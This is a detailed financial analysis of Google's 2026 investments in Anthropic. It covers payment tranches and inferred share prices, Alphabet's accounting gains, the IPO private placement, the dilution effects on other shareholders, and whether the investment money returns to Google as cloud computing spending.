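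|---|---|---|---|---|
| First $10 billion | April to June 2026 | $25.91 (probable) | 386 million | $30 billion |
| $10 billion of the conditional $30 billion | April to June 2026, probably in Series H | $58.90 (probable) | 170 million | $20 billion |
| Another $10 billion of the conditional $30 billion | 20 November 2026 | $83.00 | 120 million | $10 billion |

These prices and share counts are adjusted for the ten-for-one split in September. The amounts come from the two companies' filings, but only the November price is public. The other two prices are inferences from Alphabet's accounts and from what Amazon bought on similar terms.

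### Google paid $20 billion between April and June

As of 31 March, Google had paid none of the $40 billion, and Alphabet's first-quarter 10-Q listed all of it as future commitments. In its second-quarter 10-Q, Alphabet (2026) reported that $20.0 billion was left on 30 June, all of it conditional. The first $10 billion and $10 billion of the conditional $30 billion were no longer listed.

Bloomberg's July story on that filing, as 董 retold it, put Google's new investment for the quarter at about $10 billion by comparing the conditional $30 billion in March with the $20 billion left in June. That comparison leaves out the first $10 billion, which Google also had not paid by the end of March.

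The lower balance does not prove that Google paid $20 billion, because a commitment also shrinks if the two sides cancel part of it. Better evidence is the original cost of the private-company shares Alphabet owns, which it reports every quarter. That total rose by about $18.2 billion between March and June, from $29.5 billion to $47.6 billion. Alphabet must have spent somewhat more than the increase on new shares, because its SpaceX stake left the total when SpaceX listed in June. Some of that money may have gone to other companies, but the increase fits a $20 billion payment to Anthropic much better than a $10 billion one.

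The increase also suggests that Google received shares for its money. Alphabet says the conditional funding would come "in the form of notes receivable or equity", and notes would have counted toward this total only if they had already converted into shares.

The exact date of the first payment is unclear. PYMNTS may have been right that Google paid on 24 April, the day of the announcement. In the 10-Q it filed six days later, Alphabet mentioned data center guarantees it had signed that month but not a completed $10 billion investment. The omission suggests that Google paid in May or June, but only weakly, because Alphabet was describing its commitments as of 31 March.

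### Who supplied the other $10 billion in Series H?

Series H investors paid $65 billion for 6.7% of Anthropic, valuing the company at $965 billion. They paid $58.90 a share, almost 2.3 times what investors had paid in February.

The $65 billion round included $15 billion that hyperscalers, the largest cloud computing companies, had already committed to Anthropic, according to SmartAsset's *Anthropic IPO* (2026). Amazon supplied $5 billion of that. The other $50 billion was newly promised.

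Most or all of the other $10 billion almost certainly came from Google, whose conditional commitment fell by exactly $10 billion in the same quarter. Microsoft was the only other large cloud company known to have promised Anthropic money. Part of its commitment of up to $5 billion had already gone into Series G, so the rest could cover less than half of the $10 billion.

### Testing the Series H price

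Even if Google took part in Series H, it could have paid a different price, because Anthropic has sold shares at several prices within a single round. One way to check is to look at Alphabet's accounts.

When a private company sells new shares, Alphabet revalues the shares it already owns in that company to match the new price. Shares that it buys in the new round go into the accounts at cost, so they need no revaluation. Google owned about 1,654 million Anthropic shares just before the listing. If it owned the same number on 30 June, they were worth $97.4 billion at the Series H price. The amount Alphabet had to revalue depends on how much of the $20 billion Google had spent at that price:

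| Spent at the Series H price | Anthropic shares to revalue |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $97.4 billion |
| $10 billion | $87.4 billion |
| $20 billion | $77.4 billion |

Alphabet reported revaluing $87.9 billion of its private holdings during the quarter. This is only $0.5 billion more than the figure in the middle row, in which Google made one payment at the Series H price and the other at an earlier, lower price. That pricing also fits the April announcement, which tied the first $10 billion to the February valuation and priced later money separately.

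The close match could be partly luck, because the $87.9 billion covers every private company whose shares Alphabet revalued. Google could have paid the Series H price for both lots if Alphabet also revalued about $10 billion of shares in other companies. The top row is very unlikely, because Alphabet would have revalued more Anthropic stock than its total for all companies unless it valued its Anthropic shares at about 10% less than the Series H price.

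### Did Google have the right to buy cheaply?

Alphabet's accounts also give evidence about the price at which Google would invest the money it had not yet paid. Alphabet treats the conditional funding as a derivative, a contract whose value here depends on the price of Anthropic's stock. If the contract let Google buy shares for less than they were worth, it would appear in the accounts as an asset.

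If the March agreement had fixed the share price for all the conditional money at the Series G level of $25.91, then on 30 June the remaining $20 billion would have bought about 772 million shares, worth $45.5 billion at the Series H price. Google would have stood to gain $25.5 billion if Anthropic met all its milestones. Even if Alphabet had put the chance of that at only 10%, the contract would have been worth roughly $2.5 billion.

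Instead, Alphabet recorded a liability of $457 million and no asset. It apparently expected Google to pay slightly more under the remaining commitment than the shares or notes it would receive were worth. A fixed price near $25.91 is therefore very unlikely. The price probably follows the market, for example by using the price in Anthropic's latest funding round.

Google seems to have paid the going price for the shares it bought with the $10 billion of conditional money it had already used. The same accounts show that Alphabet's total loss on these derivatives for the quarter was $457 million, equal to the liability it recorded at the end of June. The used portion therefore seems to have produced neither a gain nor a loss.

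### Had Anthropic met a milestone by June?

Anthropic could well have met a revenue target by the time of Series H. SmartAsset puts Anthropic's run-rate revenue at just over $19 billion in early March and more than $47 billion in May. If the companies set the first target when they signed the agreement in March, that growth might have been enough to pass it. Alphabet also described Google's rights to take part in future funding as depending on the milestones, which suggests that Anthropic had to meet one before Google could use those rights.

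However, Google may have bought shares in the round and counted them against its commitment, as Amazon did. There would also be no particular reason for a payment triggered by a revenue target to arrive during a funding round or count toward the round's total.

Google's November purchase shows that its own agreement could work the same way. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026), Google was partly funding investments it had already committed to make.

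The Series H money was more likely a share purchase than a payment triggered by a target, though it could be both if Anthropic met a target and Google then took its shares in the round. If no target was involved, Google has provided $20 billion of the conditional $30 billion without Anthropic having to meet any targets. Nothing in the April announcement indicated that this was possible.

### The listing and the $10 billion share option

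Anthropic (2026) announced the $83 listing price on 18 November. The Associated Press reported the same price that evening in a story Newsday ran as *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026).

Google used its option to buy $10 billion of Class N stock at that price. EconoTimes reported that an update to the S-1 on 10 November had named Google as one of seven buyers in a $26 billion private placement, a sale of shares to selected investors outside the public offering. The others were AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC.

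Cape Fear Advisors, which reviewed the final prospectus on 19 November, reported that Google was paying $10.0 billion for 120,481,927 shares. The prospectus describes the purchase as Google's "exercise in full of its option". Anthropic announced the next day that the placement had closed at $83 a share, with Google among the buyers.

Because the option was for a fixed sum of money, a higher listing price meant fewer shares for Google. At $74, the middle of the expected range, Google would have received about 135 million shares, nearly 15 million more than it got. Amazon's convertible notes instead turn into a fixed number of shares at about $3.37 each, so a higher listing price makes them more valuable.

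The option gave Google no discount on the price other investors paid, but it guaranteed Google a large allocation when shares were scarce. *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn* (Dina, 2026) reported that investors had ordered close to seven times the number of shares on offer. Google also did not have to increase its total commitment to take part, since it was using money it had already promised.

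Anthropic also benefited, because it received $10 billion immediately that it might otherwise have had to wait for, and it paid the banks running the offering no fee on Google's shares. The banks' fee was about 56 cents per publicly offered share. At that rate, Anthropic would have paid about $68 million on Google's purchase. In exchange, Anthropic gave up the ability to call on that $10 billion later, when it might have needed the money more.

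### What Google's Class N shares give it

Google's Class N shares generally have no voting rights, but this should not reduce their sale price much, because an unaffiliated buyer would usually receive ordinary voting shares.

The vote Google gave up is also less useful than it would be at most companies. According to Anthropic's S-1, a company owned by its seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally. Google therefore could not outvote the founders even if all its shares carried votes. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can elect a majority of the board.

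Google's new shares are restricted securities, so it generally cannot resell them to the public straight away. But the buyers in the placement did not sign the lock-up agreements that stop many other shareholders from selling for a set period after a listing.

### Google's stake after the listing

The final prospectus puts Google's stake at 1,774,959,745 shares, or 13.4% of the company. Just before the listing, Anthropic had estimated 13.7%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). The $83 price reduced the number of shares Google received, and Anthropic also sold about 155 million more shares to the public than planned.

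The 13.4% leaves out another 147 million shares that the banks had an option to buy. They used it in full, which brought Google's stake down to about 13.3%. The percentage also depends on which shares are counted:

| Shares counted | Total | Google's stake |
|---|---|---|
| All issued shares | 13.37 billion | 13.3% |
| Issued shares, excluding those in Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | 12.52 billion | 14.2% |
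| All issued shares plus those Anthropic may have to issue | 18.28 billion | 9.7% |

The second row is Anthropic's count for accounting purposes, which leaves out the fund's shares because a subsidiary of Anthropic holds them. The third row is the fully diluted count, which includes employee stock options and the shares that Amazon can get for its notes. Multiplying that count by $83 gives the valuation of about $1.5 trillion in many news reports. Google's shares were worth about $147 billion at the listing price, less than the roughly $200 billion that results from applying its 13.4% to that valuation.

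If the inferred prices are right, Google bought about 676 million shares with its $30 billion, or 5.1% of all shares now issued. The other 1.1 billion shares, more than 60% of its holding, came from the roughly $3 billion it had invested before 2026. Without the 676 million newer shares, Google would own just under 9% of Anthropic.

The old 14% figure was close to right again by November, but only because Google had spent $30 billion to offset much of the dilution.

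### The effect of paying at three prices

Google's $10 billion bought 1.04% of Anthropic at the Series H valuation of $965 billion, a much smaller stake than the April headlines could have led readers to expect. At the Series G price, the full $40 billion would have bought 9.5%, which is $40 billion divided by $420 billion (the $380 billion post-money valuation from February plus Google's investment). Both percentages use the fully diluted share count, so they are not directly comparable with the 13.4% in the prospectus.

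At the February price of $25.91 a share, $40 billion would have bought about 1,544 million shares. Google received 676 million for its first $30 billion. If it also pays $83 a share for the last $10 billion, it will have received about 797 million in total, roughly half as many as at the February price.

Google's ownership limit of about 15% would probably have prevented the larger purchase anyway. Adding 1.544 billion shares to the 1.1 billion it already had would have given it about 18.6% of Anthropic's issued shares after the listing.

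### Room for the last $10 billion

Google's 13.3% stake is below the limit, but how far below is uncertain because the contract may count shares differently from the prospectus. A 12% ownership cap restricts how many of its notes Amazon can convert, yet Amazon's stake is 14.6% in the prospectus. The cap must therefore use a different count, perhaps one with a larger total or one that leaves out some of Amazon's shares. If Google's contract works similarly, Google could have more room under its limit than the prospectus figures suggest.

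Based on issued shares, another $10 billion would take Google over the limit only if it paid less than about $37 a share. The lower threshold of about $30 comes from applying Google's percentage to the fully diluted count, which also includes shares that haven't been issued yet.

Under the agreement for the November purchase, if the full $10 billion had taken Google past the limit, Google would have bought fewer shares and provided the rest of the money through a note, which EconoTimes calls a rollover note. The financing facility is part of a note purchase agreement, so Google could probably provide the last $10 billion through a note too, without immediately exceeding the limit.

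Google is unlikely to have trouble finding the money. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet had $924.4 billion of purchase commitments at the end of September, mostly for things like chips, servers and electricity. The $10 billion it may still have to provide to Anthropic is about 1% of that.

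## Whether $350 billion was a bargain price

Google probably paid much less for its first $10 billion of shares than other investors would have paid in late April. But it seems to have agreed to the deal in March, before anyone reported the higher offers. By the end of May, those shares were worth about $22.7 billion.

The argument that Google got a bargain goes like this:

1. In April, investors were ready to buy into Anthropic at a valuation of $800 billion or more.
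2. Google paid a price based on a valuation of $350 billion.
3. Google therefore got a discount of more than half.

Miami Herald made this case two days after the announcement, writing that Google was getting in at a "significant discount".

The $350 billion figure slightly overstates the discount, because Google probably paid the Series G share price, which valued Anthropic at $380 billion. That is 52.5% below $800 billion. If the $800 billion already included, say, $50 billion of new money, the right comparison is with $750 billion and the discount is 49%.

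### How firm were the offers?

The $800 billion figure comes from unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg. *Anthropic attracts investor offers at US$800 bil valuation* (Mascarenhas, Torrence and colleagues) reported on 15 April that Anthropic had received several offers for a new funding round at about that valuation or higher. Anthropic had so far resisted them. The talks were at an early stage and could still have failed.

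The story did not give the size of any offer, and a fund willing to invest $500 million at an $800 billion valuation might not have invested $10 billion at the same price. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Weighs Funding Offers at Over $900 Billion Valuation* (2026) described higher offers, but Anthropic had not accepted any of those either.

The best evidence that the offers were serious is Anthropic's Series H round, which closed on 28 May with about $50 billion of newly promised money at a pre-money valuation of $900 billion. Investors were willing to put in far more than $10 billion at that price, but they were buying into a larger business, because Anthropic's run-rate revenue had grown by more than half since early April.

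### Prices from small trades

Trading in Anthropic's existing shares also implied a higher valuation. The news site Claw Times reported that trades on Caplight, a marketplace for private-company shares, valued Anthropic at $688 billion in April, which put Google's discount at 45%. Miami Herald gave $800 billion as the price in the market for existing shares, but that number came from the offers for a new round.

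A few small trades are poor evidence of the price at which a company could raise $10 billion. Suppose a regular customer of the bakery pays a founder $10,000 for a single share. Applying that price to all 150 shares values the bakery at $1.5 million. But to raise $300,000 at that price, the bakery would have to find buyers for 30 new shares, and the customer wanted only one.

When few holders want to sell, a few eager buyers can push the price well above what a large investor would pay. But the prices in Anthropic's small trades turned out to be too low, since Series H investors paid considerably more a few weeks later.

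### Did the companies agree the price in March?

Timing is the biggest weakness in the bargain argument, because both companies' filings indicate that they had made the deal by the end of March. That timing fits Rijo's finding that Broadcom's related agreement to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes in place of chip rent took effect on 31 March.

This doesn't prove that the companies had fixed the share price by then, since they could have agreed on the amount first and the price later. But $350 billion makes much more sense as a price chosen in March, only weeks after a round had closed at that pre-money valuation, than as one chosen in late April.

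Whether that price was already low in March depends on the week. Comparing Anthropic's valuation with its run-rate revenue gives a rough idea:

| Date | Valuation | Run-rate revenue | Valuation divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early March | $380 billion | $19 billion | 20 |
| 6 April | $380 billion | $30 billion | 13 |
| May (Series H) | $965 billion | $47 billion | 21 |

In early March, the Series G price was about as high relative to revenue as the Series H price would be in May. By 6 April it looked cheap, because at 20 times revenue Anthropic would have been worth $600 billion.

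If Google and Anthropic settled the price in early March, the price was fair and Google was lucky in the month that followed. If they settled it on 31 March, both probably knew that the February valuation was out of date, because Anthropic could see its own sales and Google, which resells Claude, could see some of them.

The price Amazon paid is harder to explain by timing. Amazon announced its $5 billion purchase on 20 April, five days after Bloomberg reported the $800 billion offers, at the same valuation as Google's. It may also have agreed its price earlier, but neither company has published a date.

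### Google's gain on the first $10 billion

Dividing the Series H valuation of $965 billion by $350 billion is the simplest way to estimate Google's gain, but the result is too high because it counts money that investors put into Anthropic as growth in the value of their shares. This method gives a multiple of 2.76, which would turn $10 billion into $27.6 billion.

The bakery example shows the mistake. The first investor bought in at a pre-money valuation of $480,000, or $4,000 a share, after which the bakery had 150 shares. Suppose a later investor puts in $300,000 at a post-money valuation of $1.2 million. Dividing $1.2 million by $480,000 suggests that the first investor's stake is now worth two and a half times what it was. But the bakery was worth only $900,000 before the new money arrived, or $6,000 a share, so the first investor's shares have risen by half.

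The correct comparison is between Anthropic's value just after Google invested and its value just before the Series H money arrived. The first was $395 billion (the $380 billion from February plus $15 billion from Google and Amazon) and the second was $900 billion, which made Google's $10 billion worth about $22.8 billion.

This still assumes that Anthropic issued no other shares in between. Comparing share prices avoids that assumption. Most of the Series H money on Forge's list came in at $589.01 a share, against $259.14 for Series G, so $10 billion invested at the Series G price would be worth $22.7 billion at the Series H price.

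| Method | Calculation | Value of the first $10 billion | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline valuations | 965 ÷ 350 | $27.6 billion | $17.6 billion |
| Valuations without new money | 900 ÷ 395 | $22.8 billion | $12.8 billion |
| Share prices | 589.01 ÷ 259.14 | $22.7 billion | $12.7 billion |

Google gained more if it paid less than the Series G price. If Anthropic had been valued at only $350 billion just before Google's cash arrived, the shares Google bought would have been worth $24.7 billion at the Series H price.

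Anthropic's shares have since risen further, closing at just over $97 on their first day of trading (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). At $97, Google's first purchase was worth $37.4 billion.

However, Google got a bargain only to the extent that its shares were already worth more than $10 billion when it agreed to buy them. Its gain alone doesn't show that it got a discount, because everyone who bought at the main Series G price in February made the same percentage gain without a special deal.

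### The rest of the deal

Google bought only the first $10 billion of shares at February's Series G price, and it seems to have paid the going price for the next $20 billion. If it had bought all $40 billion at the Series G price, its gain at the Series H price would have been about $51 billion instead of $12.7 billion.

Google also agreed to supply computing power, including about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity through Broadcom from 2027, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic signs biggest compute deal yet with Google and Broadcom* (2026). Anthropic pays for its computing, but when chips are scarce, a guaranteed supply can be worth more than its price. Anthropic may have accepted a lower share price partly to get it.

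Cape Fear Advisors put Anthropic's spending commitment to Google at $121.3 billion or more. If the whole $12.7 billion gain were a hidden payment for access, it would have raised the cost of that computing by about 10%. A company short of capacity could plausibly pay that premium, but neither company has described the cheap shares as such a payment.

### The gains Alphabet reported

Alphabet has reported gains on its private holdings far larger than $12.7 billion. Most of those gains are unrelated to the price Google got in the spring.

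In the first quarter of 2026, Alphabet recorded a $36.9 billion gain on its shareholdings. According to Roytburg, this added about $28.7 billion to its profit. The difference is probably tax. None of the gain came from the new commitment, because Google had not yet paid any of the $40 billion.

Roytburg attributed the $36.9 billion gain primarily to Anthropic, but share prices suggest that Anthropic accounted for a smaller part of it. Before 2026, Google owned about 110 million pre-split Anthropic shares. The price rose from $140.97 in the September 2025 round to $259.14 in Series G, which would have added about $13 billion to their value. The same method gives a gain of $9.3 billion for the third quarter of 2025, when Alphabet reported $10.7 billion in total, so the share count is probably about right. Much of the $36.9 billion therefore seems to have come from other companies, perhaps SpaceX.

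Alphabet had about $77 billion of unrealized gains on private investments in the second quarter, or nearly $100 billion including SpaceX and other holdings, according to 董's account of a Bloomberg report. Its private holdings were worth $124.3 billion at the end of June, and a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that this was mainly Anthropic.

The $77 billion may be Alphabet's total gain since it bought the shares, rather than its gain for one quarter. Alphabet had paid $47.6 billion for the private shares it held at the end of June, and subtracting that from $124.3 billion leaves $76.7 billion.

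The inferred purchase prices give a separate estimate of what Google gained on Anthropic alone in the second quarter:

| Anthropic shares | Value before Series H | Value at the Series H price | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought before 2026 | $28.5 billion | $64.7 billion | $36.2 billion |
| First $10 billion | $10.0 billion | $22.7 billion | $12.7 billion |
| Second $10 billion | $10.0 billion | $10.0 billion | None |

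About three-quarters of the $49 billion total came from shares that Google had bought before 2026 for roughly $3 billion. Google would have made that part of the gain even if it had invested nothing in the spring, as long as Series H had gone ahead at the same price.

Press estimates of the value of Google's stake were often too high. *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) put it at roughly $135 billion after Series H by applying the old 14% figure to the $965 billion valuation. Google's actual share count gives about $97 billion.

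Alphabet records these gains as profit when it revalues its Anthropic shares after a funding round, but it receives cash only if it sells the shares. If their price fell, it would have to report losses.

Robert Willens, a tax and accounting consultant, told Roytburg that the accounting was uncontroversial, but he found it interesting that investors could influence the value of their own asset by doing business with the company. This concern is reasonable in general but applies only weakly to Google's share purchases here, because the first was probably at an existing price and other investors supplied most of the money in Series H. Google's promise of funding and chips may still have made those investors willing to pay more.

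### Did Anthropic's other shareholders lose out?

When a company sells shares for less than they are worth, its existing shareholders bear the cost. If Anthropic was worth $800 billion when it agreed to sell shares to Google, its existing shares, about 14.66 billion after adjusting for the later split, were worth $54.56 each. Google's $10 billion would have raised the company's value to $810 billion but also added 386 million shares, reducing each share's value to $53.82.

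Every existing share would have lost 1.3% of its value, or about $13,000 for an employee with $1 million of stock. Existing shareholders would have lost about $10.8 billion in total, including roughly $0.8 billion on Google's own older shares. Amazon's purchase at the same price would have increased the losses by about half. If Anthropic was worth only $380 billion when it agreed to the price, existing shareholders lost nothing.

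Anthropic had good reasons to accept the deal in March. Dozens of outside investors had just paid the same price, and Google was offering guaranteed money and promising up to $30 billion more, apparently at market prices. If Anthropic's sales had slowed in April, the February price could have looked generous. Anthropic also raised $65 billion at the higher Series H price, compared with $15 billion from Google and Amazon at the old valuation.

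The best argument against the deal is that Anthropic did not need the money. It had raised $30 billion in February, and when it filed its S-1 it still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had ever raised, according to Mowshowitz. Without Google's first $10 billion, it would still have had about $121 billion. It could have waited two months and raised the same $10 billion by selling 216 million fewer shares.

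But Anthropic could not have known in March that its valuation would more than double by the end of May. It was also taking on computing commitments that Mowshowitz puts at roughly $800 billion. A company with commitments that large benefits from having more cash than it immediately needs, because its suppliers have to believe that it can pay them. Even if waiting would have been cheaper, it was reasonable to give up at most 1.3% of each share's value in return for $10 billion, a larger line of funding and a closer relationship with a major chip supplier.

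## Whether the money returns to Google as payment for computing

Google paid for its Anthropic shares in cash, not computing, but Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033. That is about three times the full $40 billion commitment, so some of Google's money will probably return to Google. Anthropic would probably buy a lot of computing from Google even without the investment, because it has plenty of other money and has been short of capacity.

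### The April computing agreements

Anthropic (2026) called its 6 April agreement with Google and Broadcom its largest computing commitment so far. The Next Web reported that the agreement covers about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity, starting in 2027. According to Business Today, Bloomberg reported on 24 April that Google Cloud would provide five gigawatts over five years and that several more gigawatts could follow.

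The five gigawatts may include the 3.5, since Axios confirmed that the later deal expanded the earlier one. But Anthropic can either rent TPUs from Google Cloud or lease the hardware from Broadcom and install it in another company's data center. If the 3.5 gigawatts come through Broadcom and the five through Google Cloud, the total is 8.5.

A gigawatt is a billion watts, a measure of how much electricity a data center can draw at any moment, not how much computing it does. A data center drawing one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours, about as much as 800,000 American homes. If each chip drew one kilowatt, including its share of networking and cooling, a gigawatt would run a million chips. Later chips that did twice as much work per watt would double the computing with the same power.

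"Five gigawatts over five years" probably means capacity grows to five gigawatts, since data centers take years to build. If Google added one gigawatt at the start of each year, Anthropic would get 15 gigawatt-years of computing over the period, compared with 25 if all five gigawatts were running from the first day.

Capacity on this scale costs far more than Google is investing. Epoch AI, a research group, identified nearly $50 billion of debt that finances Anthropic's own building program, which includes more than one gigawatt of TPU systems and five data centers. At that cost, Google's full $40 billion would pay for roughly one gigawatt.

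### Is any of the $40 billion paid in computing?

Some headlines suggested that the $40 billion included computing. Noqta's *Google Commits Up to $40 Billion to Anthropic* (2026) added "in Cash and TPU Compute" to its headline, but the article listed five gigawatts of computing capacity on top of the $40 billion. Bloomberg Law reported that Anthropic had described the first $10 billion as cash and mentioned Google's support for its computing separately.

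Anthropic did not call the conditional $30 billion "cash", so in April it was possible that Google would provide some of it as credit for TPU time. Later filings make that unlikely. Alphabet calls the conditional money "capital funding", for which it receives notes or shares. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports from the S-1 that the first $10 billion bought nonvoting preferred shares. In November Google paid the same $83 a share as the other buyers in the private placement.

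The difference matters because Anthropic can spend cash anywhere, including on salaries or on Amazon's chips. It could use computing credits only at Google.

### How much Anthropic must spend with Google

The minimum comes from a hosting agreement that the companies signed in March 2026 and amended several times up to October. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) took the $121.3 billion figure, which covers April 2026 to July 2033, from the amended S-1 of 2 November. The figure in the first S-1, filed a week earlier, was about $114.5 billion.

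If Anthropic spends less than the minimum, it must pay Google the difference, known as a true-up, subject to some adjustments. For example, if the minimum for some period were $16 billion and Anthropic used only $12 billion of computing, it would owe Google another $4 billion. According to Zinner, Anthropic can end the agreement only if Google seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach.

Two other figures describe Anthropic's spending on Google's technology, and neither is directly comparable with the minimum:

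| Amount | What it covers | Period | Owed regardless of use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least $121.3 billion | Hosting agreement with Google | April 2026 to July 2033 | Yes |
| $125 billion to $150 billion | More TPU capacity, from Google and other providers | 2028 to 2031 | Depends on delivery and deployment |
| About $200 billion | Press report of spending with Google Cloud | Five years from 2027 | Unclear |

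Anthropic leaves the second amount out of its table of contractual commitments because it is an estimate. The third comes from The Information, a technology news site. The Decoder's *Anthropic commits $200 billion to Google Cloud over five years* said this spending was part of the five-gigawatt agreement. The third amount could combine the hosting minimum with some of the extra TPU capacity, or it could be what Google expected Anthropic to spend rather than its required minimum. The $121.3 billion is the safest figure because it comes from Anthropic's own filing.

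That figure is Anthropic's minimum, while the $40 billion is the most Google would pay. Google had paid $30 billion by 20 November, a quarter of Anthropic's minimum. Spread evenly over the contract, the minimum is about $16.5 billion a year, so the $30 billion would cover less than two years.

Even if Anthropic sent all $40 billion back to Google, it would still need at least $81.3 billion from other sources.

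### What makes funding circular

Funding is circular when a supplier finances a customer that uses the money to buy the supplier's products or services. Axios called Google's investment part of an "AI financing circle" for this reason.

The bakery from the earlier examples shows why this can mislead investors. Suppose a flour mill buys $120,000 of the bakery's shares, and the bakery spends it all on flour that cost the mill $80,000 to produce. The mill reports $120,000 of sales and a $40,000 profit. The $120,000 it invested does not count as a cost, because the mill received shares in exchange. But the mill has $80,000 less cash than before, and if the bakery has no customers, the shares are worthless.

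If the bakery has plenty of customers and already needed that much flour, the same transactions are harmless. The mill has made a real sale and bought a stake in a real business. The two cases differ in how much flour the bakery would have bought without the investment. Tracing the mill's dollars through the bakery's bank account wouldn't show this, because the bakery could spend the mill's money on wages and pay for the flour out of its sales.

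### The objection to Google's deal

Critics' first worry is that the deal inflates Google's sales. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that Anthropic's minimum payment equals about 4% of Alphabet's yearly revenue. At most a third of that payment, or roughly 1.4% of Alphabet's revenue, could come from Google's own $40 billion.

The effect on Google Cloud's expected growth is much larger. Its backlog, the future revenue customers have contracted for, roughly doubled to more than $460 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to The Decoder. Reuters' *Anthropic commits to $200B Google cloud deal with chip capacity* (2026), also citing The Information, reported that Anthropic accounted for more than 40% of it. If the $200 billion figure is right and all of it was new, Anthropic supplied most of that quarter's increase. Investors who took the backlog as a sign of broad demand for Google's computing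 would have been mistaken.

If Anthropic got into trouble, Google's shares in the company, worth about $147 billion at the listing price, would fall just as Google's largest known cloud customer struggled to pay. Anthropic faces a similar risk, because Amazon and Google are its largest investors as well as its largest revenue counterparties (PitchBook, 2026). A retreat by either would hurt Anthropic's sales and its shareholder base together.

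Another question is whether the prices are set at arm's length, as they would be between two unrelated companies. An investor that is also a supplier could overpay for shares and recover the money by overcharging for computing. That would inflate both Anthropic's valuation and Google's sales.

Outsiders have little way to check this because Anthropic redacted chip prices, among other terms. Cape Fear Advisors also found that the S-1's sections on major shareholders and related parties cover only holders of voting shares, so they leave out Google and Amazon, the investors that do the most business with Anthropic.

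### Anthropic's other sources of money

The main reply is that Anthropic has real customers. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reported that first-half sales rose to $16.3 billion from $1.16 billion a year earlier. More than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over the twelve months to September. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reported that about 80% of the first-half revenue came from businesses that pay by usage.

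Cloud marketplaces, including Google's, accounted for 48% of that revenue. The businesses buying Claude there spend their own money, so those sales are not circular. But Google, Amazon and Microsoft also buy Anthropic's models for their own use or for their products, which means part of the revenue comes from Anthropic's suppliers.

In the third quarter, Anthropic's sales covered about 97% of its operating costs, including computing, based on the $17.0 billion in revenue and $567 million operating loss reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). If Anthropic had only been passing its investors' money back to them, its losses would have been much larger.

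Anthropic's $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments was also more than its entire minimum spending commitment with Google, and only about $20 billion of that cash and investments could be attributed to Google's investments in the spring. Google has supplied about $33 billion, or 13%, of the roughly $258 billion Anthropic has raised over its history, including in the November listing.

Anthropic's contracts with other suppliers also support Google's case. Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, a SpaceX subsidiary, though either side can end those agreements early. It has also committed about $11.6 billion to the cloud company Akamai. Neither company was among the seven buyers in Anthropic's November placement, so Anthropic seems willing to sign very large computing contracts without an investment in return.

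These points answer the charge of inflated sales better than they answer the worry about risk. Anthropic's total computing and infrastructure commitments were $895.4 billion, and Sean reported that $69.8 billion of that was due within a year of 30 September, nearly 1.8 times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter spending on computing. Unless its revenue keeps growing quickly, Anthropic will need to use investors' money to pay its suppliers.

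Many of Anthropic's customers can cut their use of Claude or leave with little or no notice, according to Kahn. In June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver, which would cover about eight months of its minimum payments to Google.

### Do the contracts link the investment to the purchases?

No published term requires Anthropic to spend Google's investment on Google's computing, but Zinner reported that Anthropic's access to the remaining financing depends on conditions under "certain third-party compute agreements", as well as on revenue targets, which Anthropic says it has historically exceeded. The compute conditions are probably what Alphabet meant by "operational" milestones.

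"Third-party" suggests contracts with companies other than Google. These could still involve Google's chips, for example by covering TPUs that Anthropic leases from Broadcom or the data centers where it will install them. In that case, Anthropic might have to keep to its TPU plans to get Google's money. If the agreements cover other companies' chips, the condition would do little to bring the money back to Google.

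The companies signed both the financing agreement and the hosting agreement in March, which also suggests that they negotiated the investment and the purchases together. But Anthropic's duty to pay for computing does not appear to depend on further investment. It would owe Google the minimum through 2033 even if it never asked for the last $10 billion, which it can request until December 2030.

Amazon's contracts tie its financing more directly to its commercial dealings with Anthropic. When some of its older loans fall due, Amazon can recover the money by subtracting it from what it owes Anthropic under their commercial agreements. Zinner describes no similar right for Google.

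### What evidence would settle the question?

The most useful evidence would be a comparison between the price Anthropic pays for TPU time and the price paid by a customer of similar size in which Google has not invested. If Anthropic paid much more, that would suggest it was repaying Google for its investment. A similar price would mostly answer the objection that the two companies are not dealing at arm's length.

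The public figures allow only a crude comparison with Amazon. Anthropic's minimum with Amazon is $110 billion for up to five gigawatts, or $22 billion per gigawatt. Dividing its $121.3 billion minimum with Google by Google's five gigawatts gives about $24 billion per gigawatt. The two figures are close, but Amazon is also an investor, the contracts run for different periods, and Google's minimum may not cover exactly those five gigawatts.

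Regular true-up payments for computing Anthropic did not need would also suggest that it had bought too much to please an investor. So far it has had too little computing, and in the third quarter it spent $5 billion on short-term capacity. That spending pushed it from an operating profit of $974 million in the previous quarter to a loss.

Google has already paid three-quarters of its commitment, while most of Anthropic's payments to Google are still to come, so the next few years will test whether those payments depend on Google's investment. If Anthropic keeps buying from Google at or above the minimum and pays out of sales, the investment was not what made the purchases possible. If it can pay only by raising more money from its suppliers, the critics will have been largely right.

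### Google's guarantees of data center leases

Separately from the $40 billion, Google also guarantees AI companies' rent. A developer that wants to build a data center for a young AI company may struggle to borrow, because lenders doubt that the tenant will still be paying rent in ten years. Google promises to cover the rent if the tenant defaults, so the developer can borrow based on Google's credit.

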